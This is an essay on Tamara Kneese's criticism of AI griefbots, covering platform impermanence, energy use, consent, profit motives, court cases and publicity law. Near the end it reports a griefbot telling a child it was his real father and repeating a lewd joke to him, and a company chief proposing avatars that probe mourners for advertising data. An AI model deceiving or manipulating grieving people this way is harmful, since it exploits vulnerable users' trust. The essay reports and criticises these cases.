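# Tamara Kneese on AI griefbots and the digital resurrection of the dead

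## Kneese, griefbots and the argument of Death Glitch

Tamara Kneese is a technology scholar who studies what happens to people's data when they die. She criticises griefbots, which are chatbots, voices or avatars that use AI to imitate a particular dead person. Her main objection is that such a replica depends on a company, its software and other people's labour, none of which is likely to last. She also objects on grounds of consent, profit and natural resources, and warns that mourners may lose the same person twice.

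Researchers and journalists also call griefbots deadbots, deathbots, thanabots and ghostbots, and University of Colorado Boulder's *AI ghosts are coming* (2025) introduces "generative ghosts", a term from the researcher Jed Brubaker and a co-author. Griefbots are built from a person's digital remains, meaning the accounts, messages, recordings and other data left behind at death. The companies that manage, preserve or animate such data make up the digital afterlife industry, which is no longer tiny. The Week's *AI griefbots create a computerized afterlife* quotes a count by *Nature* of more than half a dozen ready-made platforms, along with the developers' figure of millions of users.

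### How a griefbot works

Most current griefbots run on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. To make the model write like a particular dead person, somebody has to supply material about that person, such as text messages, emails, social media posts, transcripts of recordings, or the mourner's memories. There are two common ways to do this. In prompting, the maker puts the material, or a description drawn from it, before the conversation as instructions and leaves the model unchanged. In fine-tuning, the maker trains the model further on the person's writing, adjusting its internal numbers to make that person's phrasing more likely. Joshua Barbeau was an early and much-discussed user. Communications of the ACM recounts that, eight years after his girlfriend's sudden death, he gave a paid AI tool her text messages and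 Facebook account, then exchanged texts with the result.

A cloned voice or face is separate from the words it delivers, which can come from any source. In June 2022 Amazon showed its Alexa assistant reading from *The Wizard of Oz* to a child in a synthetic version of the child's dead grandmother's voice. Kneese opened an essay for *The Baffler* with this demonstration, and the passage that Longreads reprinted includes the Amazon scientist's description of it as voice conversion rather than speech generation.

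Where a service's sentences come from matters much more than how they sound. Some services only play back what a person recorded while alive, while others compose new sentences in the person's name. In *Synthetic afterlives*, Kidd and Nieto McAvoy (2025) tried two services of each kind, spending about two days on each. They used their own data because they did not want to experiment on people who might be grieving.

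They recorded 20 memories each for the playback services, Almaya and HereAfter. The software filed the recordings under headings such as childhood or work and retrieved them when a user asked. A retrieval bot can return the wrong clip or have nothing to return, and its fixed headings limit what a person records, but it contains only memories the person chose to tell.

The other two services, Séance AI and You, Only Virtual, generate new text. Séance AI ran on GPT-4, now an old model, and worked from biographical details and writing samples. When Kidd and Nieto McAvoy gave it emails, it wrote stiffly. When they gave it WhatsApp messages from the same people, it wrote short sentences with emojis and exclamation marks. It could not switch between the two styles as a person would. You, Only Virtual asked for a character sketch ("funny and kind", "energetic and driven") and then kept repeating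 it. Some outputs invented a "memory". The researchers had reservations before the test and played both the dead and the bereaved, so their discomfort is poor evidence of how a mourner would feel, but their description of what the software does is more useful.

These inventions result from how the model generates text. If a mourner asks about a day at the seaside that none of the messages mention, a retrieval bot has no recording to play, but a generative model still produces a likely reply, which may be false. No step checks the reply against what happened, and there is no record of most private memories to check it against. A developer can instruct the model to admit ignorance, but that conflicts with the instruction to stay in character.

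A recent case shows how hard it can be to detect such an invention. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai interviewed 26 mourners who had each used a bot of a dead loved one for at least a month. *The Dead Did Not Say That* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that one of them had built a bot of her grandmother on a general-purpose platform from her own recollections. When she showed it a photograph, the bot replied that it had been very windy that day, and that the woman had refused her scarf and wrapped it round her grandmother's neck instead. She could not tell whether she had forgotten this or the bot had made it up, and her grandmother, the only person who could have told her, was dead. Helena Ward, a philosopher at Oxford, has since named the problem "mnemonic distortion". Better models may not solve it, because a more fluent model also invents more plausibly. Users may not mind the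 inaccuracy, and *AI 'ghosts' can comfort mourners* (Hulick, 2026) reports on a small study in which emotional fit seemed to matter more than accuracy in making a bot feel real.

### Kneese's career

Kneese began working on this subject long before the current AI models existed. She earned her doctorate in media, culture and communication at New York University, began studying Facebook in 2006, and taught media studies at the University of San Francisco. She then moved into the technology industry as director of developer engagement on Intel's green software team, and was afterwards lead researcher at the Green Software Foundation. In July 2023 Data & Society (2023), a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, announced that she would lead its new Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab, or AIMLab. She went on to direct the institute's Climate, Technology, and Justice programme,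 and later became a senior research scientist at Partnership on AI. In September 2026 she began a one-year Practitioner Fellowship at the University of Virginia, where, according to the UVA Environmental Institute, she is studying data centres and the communities beside them.

This history helps to explain why Kneese begins with the servers, the contractors and the electricity bill rather than the mourner's state of mind, where a psychologist might begin. Her research did include mourners, some of whom have kept up with the profiles of dead relatives for 15 years or more. But a profile does not reply, so her evidence about profiles cannot show how a talking replica affects grief.

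### The thesis of the book

Yale University Press published *Death Glitch: How Techno-Solutionism Fails Us in This Life and Beyond* in August 2023. Kneese told Hannabach (2023), in *Tamara Kneese on Death in the Digital Platform Age*, that the book is fundamentally about how commercial platforms are incompatible with long-term relationships with the dead. Companies build their products for quick release, constant updating and early replacement, while mourning and inheritance continue over decades and generations. Digital remains therefore survive only if people keep maintaining them. Relatives look after accounts, moderators process requests, and engineers keep old formats readable. Techno-solutionism, the belief that technology can solve deep social or human problems, ignores this labour and treats mortality and grief as faults that a product could repair.

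Kneese uses the term "death glitch" for the way a user's death disrupts a platform and exposes the human work and fragile systems behind it. She draws on the sociologist Susan Leigh Star, who held that people notice infrastructure mainly when it breaks down. Facebook's founders, for example, designed it for students at elite colleges and gave little thought to users who might die. After the mass shooting at Virginia Tech in 2007, the company said it would deactivate the victims' profiles after 30 days, its usual practice, and was surprised when friends and relatives petitioned to keep them as shrines. The staff behind an apparently automatic system became visible during the pandemic, when Facebook warned that requests to memorialise a profile would take longer than usual because so many people had died and so few employees were available.

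People can also make use of a glitch in Kneese's sense. In *Coding the Dead*, published in the Cleveland Review of Books, she describes a glitch as an "unexpected and potentially transformative moment". She applies the word to gig workers who used the fundraising site GoFundMe to draw attention to colleagues killed at work and demand death benefits.

"Incompatibility" is too strong a word for this evidence. Facebook is more than 20 years old, and by Kneese's own account some mourners have used it as a memorial for most of that time. She also grants that platforms have a commercial reason to keep dead users' profiles, because friends of the dead stay on an ageing site to be near those profiles and continue to produce engagement. She replies that the profiles also cost money to store and create security risks, and that the attention they attract need not turn into profit. A safer thesis is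 that a platform will keep the dead only while it pays to do so, and that mourners have little say in when it stops. The same applies to a griefbot hosted by a company, which also has to pay to run a model every time someone speaks to it.

### An old promise in a new product

Kneese's second historical claim is that each technological fad brings some promise of digital immortality. In the Institute of Network Cultures' *Interview with Tamara Kneese about Death Glitch*, she told the media theorist Geert Lovink that this sometimes gives her déjà vu. She dates an early wave of posthumous chatbots to the early and middle 2000s. During the cryptocurrency boom, companies offered to turn customers into NFTs, unique tokens on a blockchain, as a way of living on, and generative AI followed. She describes the underlying fantasy as the idea that enough data will reproduce a whole person, who can then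 stand in for the original at a business meeting or keep talking to the family after the funeral.

In practice, the two uses overlap. In her April 2024 talk *Making Kin with Chatbots at the End of the World*, Kneese (2024) gave the example of Blake Lemoine, an engineer who lost his job at Google after publicly calling its LaMDA model sentient. Lemoine later joined a start-up that makes chatbot versions of living people so that they can reach more followers on social media, and has suggested that these chatbots might also talk to relatives after the person dies.

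Another of her examples is Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, who has worked for decades to recreate his father as a chatbot. His father died in 1970, and Kurzweil draws on letters, photographs and documents kept in a storage unit. Kneese finds it ironic, in a way the industry rarely mentions, that such a prominent example of digital resurrection depends on a physical archive, while people who keep their lives on websites and platforms may leave their descendants much less to work with.

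The repetition of the promise is good evidence about marketing, which Kneese has watched for close to 20 years. Most of the earlier companies did disappear, as she writes in University of Helsinki's *Mining the dead*. But the product behind the promise has changed. A generative bot can hold a long conversation on subjects its makers never anticipated, and Kneese herself said in the April talk that large language models make convincing replicas feel more feasible. She replied that a convincing replica still needs "massive amounts of work" to keep it online, an objection that would apply even to a perfect griefbot.

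### The dated record

Most of what Kneese has said about griefbots she said outside the book, in a run of essays, talks and interviews that began in the summer it came out. The last with a firm date is a podcast conversation with the technology critic Paris Marx, Marx (2024), in *What Happens to Our Digital Footprints When We Die?*

| Date | Statement |
|---|---|
| July 2023 (released 14 November 2023) | Podcast interview with Hannabach |
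| 21 August 2023 | Essay in *Wired*, "Using Generative AI to Resurrect the Dead Will Create a Burden for the Living" |
| September 2024 at the latest | Essay in *The Baffler*, opening with the Alexa demonstration |
| 13 April 2024 | Talk to the Mormon Transhumanist Association |
| 16 May 2024 | Interview with Lovink for the Institute of Network Cultures |
| 26 September 2024 | *Tech Won't Save Us* episode with Marx |
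| April 2024 or later | Blog post for the University of Helsinki |
| Between August 2023 and December 2025 | Interview in the Cleveland Review of Books |

Three of these dates are estimates. Marx's episode notes mention the *Baffler* essay, so it came out before the episode. The Helsinki post cites an article from April 2024, so it was published then or later. The Cleveland interview introduces Kneese as head of AIMLab, a job she had left by the time Data & Society (2025) listed her as director of its climate programme for an event that December.

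Her tone shifts from one statement to the next. She told Hannabach that reviving dead people without their consent or their family's was "plainly unethical", and listed chatbot versions of Harriet Tubman among technologies that people may not need. In the Cleveland interview, she acknowledged that a replica might comfort some mourners and said she was "somewhat sympathetic" to Kurzweil's project. The Helsinki post is the most radical, placing resistance to AI revivals of the dead alongside movements to abolish harmful uses of AI.

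There are no known press remarks by Kneese on griefbots from 2025 or 2026, and her recent public work is about climate and data centres. Her criticisms therefore address the products and promises of 2024 and earlier. The last one with a firm date came two years before the Fudan interviews drew attention.

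## What failed start-ups and fieldwork show about keeping the digital dead

The fieldwork behind *Death Glitch* began in 2009 with new companies that promised to preserve people's digital possessions for ever. In *Breakdown as Method*, Kneese (2022) recalls that an anthropologist in her department heard the plan in a lift and replied, "Good luck, that stuff won't last". Most of the sites closed while she was studying them, and her ethnography of an industry became a history of failed attempts.

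### The method of the book

Kneese interviewed the founders of these companies, relatives who looked after dead people's profiles and blogs, and transhumanists, who hope to overcome human limits, including death, through technology. In 2019 she travelled to Provo, Utah, to meet members of the Mormon Transhumanist Association. She also opened accounts with the start-ups and took screenshots along the way, including of the emails that announced their closure. She got much of her other material from archived web pages. Most of the fieldwork took place in the United States.

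She calls her approach "breakdown as method" because it starts from the moments when a system fails. In *Death, Disrupted*, Kneese (2019) describes a British woman who died of cancer. Her husband sent PayPal her death certificate and will, as the company had asked, but PayPal still wrote to the dead woman that she had breached her contract by failing to pay. For an account to close after its owner dies, somebody has to report the death, and a person or system at the company has to register it.

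Kneese's interviews and screenshots are good evidence of what upkeep involves, what founders promised and which companies closed, but they cannot show how often companies in the industry fail or how many hours a typical relative spends on upkeep. The method also favours failures, because a researcher who looks for breakdowns will find them and has less to write about a memorial page that has run without problems for 15 years. Kneese acknowledges that screenshots record one person's view of a page and leave out a great deal. She has increasingly avoided quoting or analysing people's private moments of mourning, which is considerate but leaves readers with less evidence to check.

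In *Tamara Kneese, Death Glitch*, a review for the *International Journal of Communication*, Maddalena (2024) counts the method among the book's most valuable contributions. Maddalena's main reservation is that Kneese uses words such as "ritual", "ghosts" and "sacred spaces" without theorising them, and never asks what death is. This gap affects Kneese's argument that technological solutions are "incommensurable with the sacred rituals" that people attach to the online traces of the dead. Without an account of what makes a ritual sacred, it is hard to say why a griefbot could not become part of one.

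The book shows in detail how platforms mishandle death, but it explains much less about how a platform designed with death in mind would work. Kneese has made most of her suggestions in interviews. In a *Guardian* interview reprinted by the Taipei Times (2023), she favoured regulation requiring companies to have a comprehensive way of dealing with digital remains. In the Institute of Network Cultures interview, she told Lovink that well-funded public archives would be a more prudent place to keep digital remains than platforms or start-ups, though she was not sure what the solution was.

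### From upkeep to impermanence

Kneese's argument against permanence starts with the work of maintaining digital remains. One of her cases is Derek K. Miller, who blogged about his illness until he died in 2011. His widow, Airdrie, maintains what he left online. Relatives in this position may have to pay for the domain name and hosting, and they may end up answering emails from new readers. They also move files to new hard drives as old ones wear out, or to a new storage company when the old one goes bankrupt. In Data & Society's *Caring for Digital Remains*, Kneese and the scholar Tonia Sutherland add the work of dealing with each company's bureaucracy.

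Her interviews about smart homes come closer to the griefbot case, because the heir takes over a running system that someone else set up to suit themselves. She spoke to people who had become caretakers of such houses after the owner died or moved away. An alarm developed a strange fault, the lights drifted off schedule, and nobody could work out how to reprogram the blinds.

Paid workers also do some of the upkeep. Kneese points to content moderators and data annotators, who label the examples AI systems learn from, and says that women and marginalised people in the global South often do this work. She interviewed founders, carers and transhumanists, so on this point she relies more on other scholars, including Sarah T. Roberts, who studies content moderators.

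Formats also become outdated, and companies close. Life Naut, a transhumanist project that promised to preserve a person's "mind file" until technology could revive it, had a demonstration chatbot on its home page. The avatar depended on Flash, obsolete browser software, and when Kneese visited, it produced an error message. Kneese also listed ten digital estate start-ups that had disappeared by 2019, among them Legacy Locker, Entrustet and Deathswitch. Most of the founders she had interviewed had left the business. She told the Cleveland Review of Books that most such start-ups failed long before they could pass anything from one generation to the next.

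If a griefbot needs constant work, and the people and companies that do the work come and go, then no company can honestly sell one as permanent. This is a modest conclusion, since paper burns and photographs fade too. Kneese grants that they also need care, though "not the same degree of perpetual upkeep". The important difference is that a box of letters can survive 30 years of neglect in an attic, while a hosted griefbot may stop soon after the first unpaid bill. Permanence may matter little to a mourner who wants a few months of conversation, but even that mourner could lose the bot before being ready.

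The Virginia Tech case complicates the story of decay, because users forced a large company to preserve the profiles of the dead. Until then, Facebook deactivated a dead user's profile if the family supplied an obituary and a death certificate, and otherwise left it as it was. After journalists began to use the victims' profiles as a source, Facebook planned to take them all down, but the petition from friends and relatives made it change its policy. Kneese gives Facebook some credit for what it has done since, but she still complains that it applies one set of rules to every culture and that few people appoint a "legacy contact" to look after their profile.

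Customers of a griefbot start-up have less leverage, because Facebook could afford to grant the petition and a company that has run out of money cannot.

### Whether old failures predict new ones

The ten companies on Kneese's list were digital estate planners that handled passwords, accounts and farewell messages. Many offered their services free, which she gives as a reason they folded so fast. Griefbot companies commonly charge, and demand appears to be rising. Marketplace's *Talking with AI ghosts of loved ones* (October 2026) described a growing market. The old failures are therefore an imperfect guide to the new companies, though griefbot companies also have to pay to run a generative model, which the estate planners did not.

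Kneese's argument, however, holds even if griefbot companies are no more likely to fail than other companies. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has a one in ten chance of closing each year. Its chance of lasting 30 years is about 4 per cent (0.9^30). If the yearly risk is only one in 50, the chance rises to about 55 per cent, which is still low for something that a grandchild is supposed to inherit.

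The best test so far is StoryFile, which records people answering questions on video and uses AI to let viewers talk with the recording. It filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy protection in May 2024. The court papers listed assets of $1.5 million and liabilities of $10.5 million, according to Westfair Online, and in them the interim chief executive, James Fong, said the company had continued to "hemorrhage cash". Fong told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune (2024), that StoryFile was setting up a "fail-safe" that would let families get all their materials if it folded.

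Unlike the estate planners, which folded, StoryFile continued under a new owner after its bankruptcy. That September an official of the US Trustee's Office, which oversees bankruptcies, challenged the plans for a sale, according to Law360's *StoryFile, Inc*. Key 7 Investment Company bought the assets in February 2025. StoryFile's announcement (2025) promised new products and noted that an installation at the National World War II Museum in New Orleans was still running, but it did not mention the fail-safe or the recordings that families had already made. The company's position in late 2026 is unclear. A bankruptcy can thus leave a service running under an owner whom the customers did not choose, an outcome that Kneese's list of closures barely covers.

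HereAfter AI, one of the playback services that Kidd and Nieto McAvoy tried, still had its app on sale in April 2026, but its status later in the year is also unclear. Its promises show how well the industry understands the objection. According to HereAfter AI's *How does HereAfter work?*, every customer will be able to download their recordings if the company shuts down. While it remains open, only members on the "Unlimited" plan can request the audio files. Customers can also make a single payment and "never pay again". That is convenient for a family that might forget to renew a subscription, but the company then has to cover its continuing costs from reserves or new customers.

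There is less evidence about You, Only Virtual, a service that builds new sentences from a person's messages. It launched as a subscription in December 2021. In the company's press release (You, Only Virtual, 2021), founder Justin Harrison said the first replica was based on his relationship with his mother, who had advanced cancer. *AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive. Should They?* (University of Georgia) reports that the company later gave one family of testers free, permanent access. That access can last no longer than the company does. In September 2026, *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη αλλάζει το πένθος* (Madata.GR, 2026), a Greek news item, still presented Harrison's story as an example of how AI changes grief, which is evidence of interest in him but not of a working service.

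None of the three had clearly vanished, which counts against a simple prediction that griefbot companies would disappear as the estate planners did. But You, Only Virtual's product is five years old, which is too young to show whether such a memorial can pass from one generation to another.

A griefbot can also fail while the company that sells it stays in business. The Associated Press reported that a replica made by the start-up Eternos ran partly on models from Meta, OpenAI and Mistral, any of which could withdraw or alter them. Large companies do drop products. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported in March that OpenAI would end both its Sora video app and other developers' access to the video generator, at a time when computing power was scarce. Companion apps, which offer an invented friend rather than a dead relative, also close. Wilkins' *AI Companion App Shuts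 Down Amid Controversy* reported that the founders of one such app, Dot, were closing it and acknowledged that many users would lose "a friend, confidante, and companion".

### Exports and home-run models

A download protects some griefbots much better than others. HereAfter AI's recordings are ordinary audio, so a family that has the files can play them all on almost any device. The family loses only the software that finds an answer to a spoken question.

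The export is less useful with a generative griefbot, because the company that owns the model keeps it, and the model writes the replies. The family usually has the messages already, because they supplied them. If they give those messages to another company's model, it will produce a different imitation, which may be more fluent but still sound wrong to someone used to the old one.

A family could avoid this by running the griefbot at home on an openly released model. They would have a copy of every part, including the model, so no company could retire it, update it or raise the price. Kneese came close to this point when she told Lovink that hard drives and USB sticks decay but are "more reliable than the web", and that not everyone is going to maintain their own Linux server. Her reservation about servers is fair, because somebody in the family has to set up the system, keep a backup and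 find a machine that will run it in 20 years' time. Relatives, who in her account already do too much of this labour, would take over the company's share.

Even so, local models weaken her argument more than she acknowledges. A hosted griefbot needs somebody to keep a service running every day, whether or not anyone uses it. A family can leave a copy on a drive in a drawer and return to it after a year or two without paying anybody in the meantime. The copy will not last as long as paper, but it can still work after the company closes. Kneese can still argue that keeping a local copy takes skill and effort, which will be hardest for families who have little of either to spare.

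### Electricity and water

Kneese also objects to the resources that griefbots use. In her April 2024 talk, she said that a ChatGPT query required ten times the energy of a Google search. She also cited an International Energy Agency estimate that cryptocurrency and AI would double data centres' consumption by 2026, to as much as Japan uses in a year. Both figures were current at the time but are now out of date.

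The ratio of ten matches the IEA's comparison of 0.3 watt-hours for a search with 2.9 watt-hours for a ChatGPT request. By Google's own measurement, published in August 2025, the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, less than the older figure for a search, and 0.26 millilitres of water. The forecast has also changed. In April 2025 the IEA estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and expected them to use about 945 by 2030, slightly more than Japan uses now. That forecast has data centres reaching Japan's level of consumption four years later than Kneese said, though the earlier forecast also counted cryptocurrency, so the two are not strictly comparable.

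At Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours per message, a mourner who sends a griefbot 50 messages a day, or 18,250 a year, would use roughly 4.4 kilowatt-hours of electricity. A two-kilowatt heater uses that much in a little over two hours. The messages would also use less than five litres of water. At the older figure of 2.9 watt-hours, the year's electricity would be about 53 kilowatt-hours.

A real griefbot may well use more energy per message than a median prompt. The software typically sends the model the dead person's material and the recent conversation along with each new message, and a synthetic voice or face needs more computing. Even if every message took ten times Google's figure, the total for the year would be 44 kilowatt-hours, which is small compared with a household's other electricity use.

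The same holds for griefbots as a group. If ten million people each sent 50 median messages a day, they would use about 44 million kilowatt-hours a year, roughly one ten-thousandth of what data centres consumed in 2024. The resource argument therefore gives an individual mourner very little reason to avoid griefbots. It is much stronger against the AI build-out as a whole, but companies would be building those data centres even without griefbots.

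Kneese anticipated part of this reply when she said, before giving her figures in 2024, that it was hard to capture AI supply chains "through metrics alone". An average per prompt leaves out the energy used to train the model and manufacture the chips. It also doesn't show where the water comes from. Even if each message uses only a few drops, a data centre draws all of its cooling water from particular sources, and in the University of Helsinki post she describes such centres as draining water, land and energy from neighbouring communities. In a region already short of water, a global average doesn't show the harm to people living nearby.

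## What particular products and disputes show about consent and profit

Kneese's main example of the profit motive is Amazon's Alexa demonstration. In her *Baffler* essay, she wrote that the fantasy of hearing from a dead grandmother "barely covers for Amazon's real goal", which she took to be collecting and selling data from people's homes. In her April 2024 talk, she called mourning "a backdoor for surveillance". As evidence, she cited a September 2023 announcement that Amazon would use households' private conversations with Alexa to help train the assistant's language model, and added that these would "presumably" include conversations with dead relatives.

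The "presumably" matters because Amazon presented the grandmother's voice as a prototype, and its announcement 15 months later concerned Alexa in general. Neither is evidence that Amazon ever recorded a mourner talking to a dead relative's voice. The case does show a motive, since a company that has microphones in people's homes and can use the recordings gains if people have a reason to say more intimate things to its devices.

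### Advertising and data

Better evidence for the charge came a year after Kneese's last dated remarks on griefbots, and she is not known to have discussed it. NPR's *AI 'deadbots' are persuasive*, broadcast in August 2025, included an interview with Alex Quinn, the chief executive of StoryFile's parent company. Quinn disliked the idea of a replica grandmother endorsing products, but he was "absolutely interested" in putting commercial breaks into people's conversations with avatars of the dead, and in having the avatars find out what the living person likes. "We can instruct those avatars to actually probe for information," he said, and gave a favourite athlete as an example.

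Kneese had to infer this practice from Amazon's behaviour, but here the head of a griefbot company describes it. It was still only an idea, and Quinn said he had not seen many companies adopt such uses. HereAfter AI and Project December, another griefbot service, made their money from subscriptions or an upfront fee. But the AI researcher James Hutson pointed out to NPR that streaming subscribers have grudgingly accepted adverts on top of what they pay, so a fee is weak protection against adverts.

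Meta's patent is weaker evidence, since companies patent many things they never build, and Kneese is not known to have commented on it either. According to the University of Georgia page, the patent covers using AI to "simulate" a dead person's social media activity, and Meta has said it has no plans to go ahead. The idea does fit Kneese's point that dead friends' profiles keep people on an ageing platform, since a profile that kept posting would give them more reason to stay.

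Griefbots also create a new kind of record. Many grieving people imagine conversations with the dead, and Dazed noted in 2026 that a company can own those conversations once they move to a chatbot. This is true whether or not the company shows adverts.

### The Kurzweils' chatbot

The replica of Ray Kurzweil's father raises the question of who controls a griefbot's output. In 2018 Kurzweil's daughter Amy, a cartoonist for *The New Yorker*, digitised her grandfather Fred's handwritten papers, and the family had a chatbot made from them. Morris and Brubaker (2024) explain in *Generative Ghosts* that "Fredbot" answered each question with an exact quotation from Fred's writing. To use it, Amy Kurzweil had to go to the Google office where her father worked.

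Kneese draws on Amy Kurzweil's graphic memoir, *Artificial: A Love Story*. Amy was not allowed to keep a record of the chatbot's answers, or even a photograph she had taken. Her partner explained that the family might own the source material but not the words as rearranged by a technology company's algorithm.

Every sentence Fredbot used was Fred's, and the family owned the paper it was written on, yet a company still decided who could take the conversation home. The case is unusual because Fredbot was a demonstration inside Ray Kurzweil's workplace, so the restrictions may have been tighter than those in an ordinary customer's contract. The family also still had the letters and could have started again with other software.

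Kneese has some sympathy for the project. Her reservation, in the Cleveland Review of Books interview, was that it depended on proprietary software outside the family's control. Because her concern here is ownership, a replica that the family ran on its own machine would largely address it. Amy Kurzweil felt "some communion" with her grandfather through the bot, but she thinks of such chatbots as artistic representations, closer to plays or poems than to a treatment for grief.

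### George Carlin and the actors' union

In January 2024 an unauthorised comedy special, *I'm Glad I'm Dead*, imitated the voice and manner of George Carlin, who died in 2008. His daughter was very distressed. Kneese cites the special as a case in which relatives never consented. She notes that the script "turned out to not be written by AI after all" but by a man she considers much less funny than Carlin.

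That correction makes the case more useful as evidence about consent, because the daughter's complaint is just as strong if a human wrote the jokes. She was hurt that somebody put words in her father's mouth and published them, which a human writer could do with a cloned voice. The special is poor evidence that AI replaces living workers, though, because it gave a living writer a job.

Kneese's argument about work draws on the example of SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union. The union went on strike in 2023 partly over fears that Hollywood studios would use AI versions of actors, and its negotiations covered the likenesses of dead actors. Kneese told the Cleveland Review of Books that the dream of casting deepfake actors, or of publishing new titles by dead writers, is "a fantasy about cutting labor costs".

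Consent does not resolve this objection. Even if an actor agreed in life to appear in films after death, and the heirs are glad of the money, a living actor still loses the part. Morris and Brubaker count this kind of arrangement among the possible benefits of a griefbot. They imagine an author whose replica keeps writing and supports the family, much like life insurance. They also accept that widespread paid work by the dead could affect the wages and jobs of the living. An actors' union can bargain over this because its members face a few large employers. Mourners have no such union, which may be why the clearest resistance to digital resurrection has come from people defending their jobs.

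### Who can give permission

Kneese's argument about consent has two parts. In one, she asks who should have the right to turn a dead person's data into a chatbot. She lists a close relative, a friend, the executor of the estate and perhaps an employer as possibilities. In the talk she added companies, but she does not choose between them. She also does not mention strangers, although a Character.AI user made a chatbot of Jennifer Crecente, a murdered young woman, without permission. The company acknowledged that this broke its rules only after a public outcry.

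The other part concerns relationships, because one person's data, she told the Cleveland Review of Books, is "an entire constellation of interactions and relations with others". An archive of a woman's messages might contain what her sister wrote about her divorce and what a friend admitted to her. Neither of them agreed to have their words used for a chatbot, and the woman could not have agreed for them.

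Permission given in life would settle much of the question of authority and answer Kneese's complaint that the dead have not consented. It is far better than a relative's guess, but few people leave clear instructions. Dolly Parton said in 2023 that she had yet to decide how far to take part in "that high-tech stuff". She died in August 2026, and the decision now lies with her estate, according to Afterlife AI's *ELVIS Act Explained* (2026), a guide from a company that sells digital personas.

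Even clear permission has limits. Someone who agrees to let a bot that imitates them comfort their husband has not agreed to let it advertise shirts to him. No one can review in advance what a generative model will write. Morris and Brubaker give the example of a model that correctly infers from the data that the dead person was gay, and reveals it, although that person had never come out. They also imagine an abusive husband who builds a bot to keep abusing his family after his death. He has consented to everything, but his surviving family needs protection.

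The Gowin family, who test You, Only Virtual's software, show how a replica can use data from people other than its subject. Jason Gowin, a comedian, made an avatar of himself after a cancer diagnosis, so his consent is not in doubt. His son Jayce, now ten, talks to it a few times a week. According to the University of Georgia page, the model improves with use, so the boy's conversations help shape the replica of his father. The bot told Jayce that it was his real dad until his parents instructed it not to, and it has repeated a lewd joke from Gowin's stage act to him.

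Taken strictly, the argument from relationships would also rule out memoirs and collections of letters, which are full of people who never agreed to appear in them. Few readers would want to ban those. Justin Harrison, the founder of You, Only Virtual, has in effect offered a narrower answer by saying that he wanted only "my mom, for me", not a universal version of his mother. A bot built from one mourner's own correspondence contains fewer strangers' secrets than one built from a whole inbox, and the mourner wrote half of that correspondence.

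This suggests a rule for relatives who disagree. A dead person's refusal should stand. If there are no instructions, a mourner could reasonably make a private bot from messages they exchanged with the dead person, even if a brother objects, because he need never talk to it. A bot that anybody publishes, sells or uses to persuade people should need the agreement of all the closest relatives, because none of them can avoid its effects. Eugenia Kuyda released a bot of her friend Roman on app stores, and his family and friends had mixed reactions. By contrast, a man called Anthony made a private bot of his cousin for $30, and his family disliked the idea but came to accept it. The rule works less well for children, since a widow who gives her son a bot of his father decides for the son too.

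### Christopher Pelkey and Joaquin Oliver

Two later avatars bear on whether a family's permission is enough, though Kneese is not known to have discussed either. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in Arizona in 2021. At the sentencing in May 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI likeness of her brother addressed the court. According to NPR's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025), ten people spoke in support of Pelkey, and the video came last. It opened with a statement that the figure was an AI recreation.

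Wales had written the words herself. At a Harvard event in October 2026, she said that she had left out anything she was not sure her brother would say. O'Grady (2026) reports in *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living* that she did not have him forgive Horcasitas. Instead, she gave him a general line, "I believe in forgiveness and in God who forgives." Judge Todd Lang took it as more personal. "I heard the forgiveness," he said, according to WOKV, adding that he felt it was genuine. He then sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, one year more than the prosecutors had requested.

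According to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026), the state argued on appeal that the video clearly credited the sister and was no different from other videos shown at sentencings. The Arizona Court of Appeals disagreed, and on 30 September 2026 it upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence because the judge had relied on an unreliable video. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes the judges as writing that no earlier Arizona case had dealt with such evidence.

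Nobody in that courtroom was selling anything, a close relative had given permission and taken care over the script, and the video was clearly labeled. It still led a judge to treat a sister's guess about the dead man's feelings as what he actually felt, when another man's liberty was at stake. The ruling protects the defendant's right to a fair sentence and decides nothing about Pelkey's consent, but it suggests that a family's authority over a likeness should not extend to giving evidence in the dead person's name. It is also a reason not to rely on labels alone.

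Joaquin Oliver died in the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. In July 2025 his family had an AI avatar of him argue for tougher gun laws in an interview with the journalist Jim Acosta. His father, Manuel, described it to NPR as "just another advocacy tool". In 2020 the campaign group Change the Ref had made an AI video of Oliver urging people to vote for gun control, which many viewers found creepy or even "sacrilegious", according to Mind Matters (2023). His parents have a better claim than anybody to speak about his death, but it is less clear whether they can speak as him, because he never had the chance to hold views on a campaign that began with his killing. The stakes are lower than in a sentencing, because viewers can argue with an interview or switch it off.

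### The law in late 2026

American law approaches these disputes mainly through the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name, image, voice and likeness. According to *Explaining right of publicity* (Rijo, 2026), 35 states recognised it by 2020. Some states extend it beyond death, and several have added rules for AI since 2020.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, makes a person's voice, including an AI simulation of it, their property. Afterlife AI explains that the person, or later the estate, can sue anyone who knowingly publishes an unauthorised copy, uses one to sell something, or distributes a tool built to clone that voice. The right lasts at least ten years after death, and longer if the estate keeps using it. *AI Twin Laws Reshape Athlete Likeness Rights* (Blake, 2026) notes that California has one law on contracts for replicas and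 another on the likenesses of the dead, and that Washington has its own replica law. *Is This Real?*, an overview by the law firm Wiley, describes a growing number of states that impose civil or criminal liability for AI impersonation.

These laws suit the Carlin special much better than the ordinary griefbot. A widow who exchanges texts with an imitation of her husband publishes nothing, and a text-only bot has no voice for the ELVIS Act to protect. The laws also only partly resolve Kneese's question about authority. They favour the estate, whose executor may not be the closest mourner, and treat the likeness as an asset the estate can license. They do nothing for the friends whose messages are in the archive. The lawyer Jeffrey Rosenthal told NPR that if a replica grandmother did start advertising, it would be unclear whether the software company, the advertiser or the owner of the rights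 was liable.

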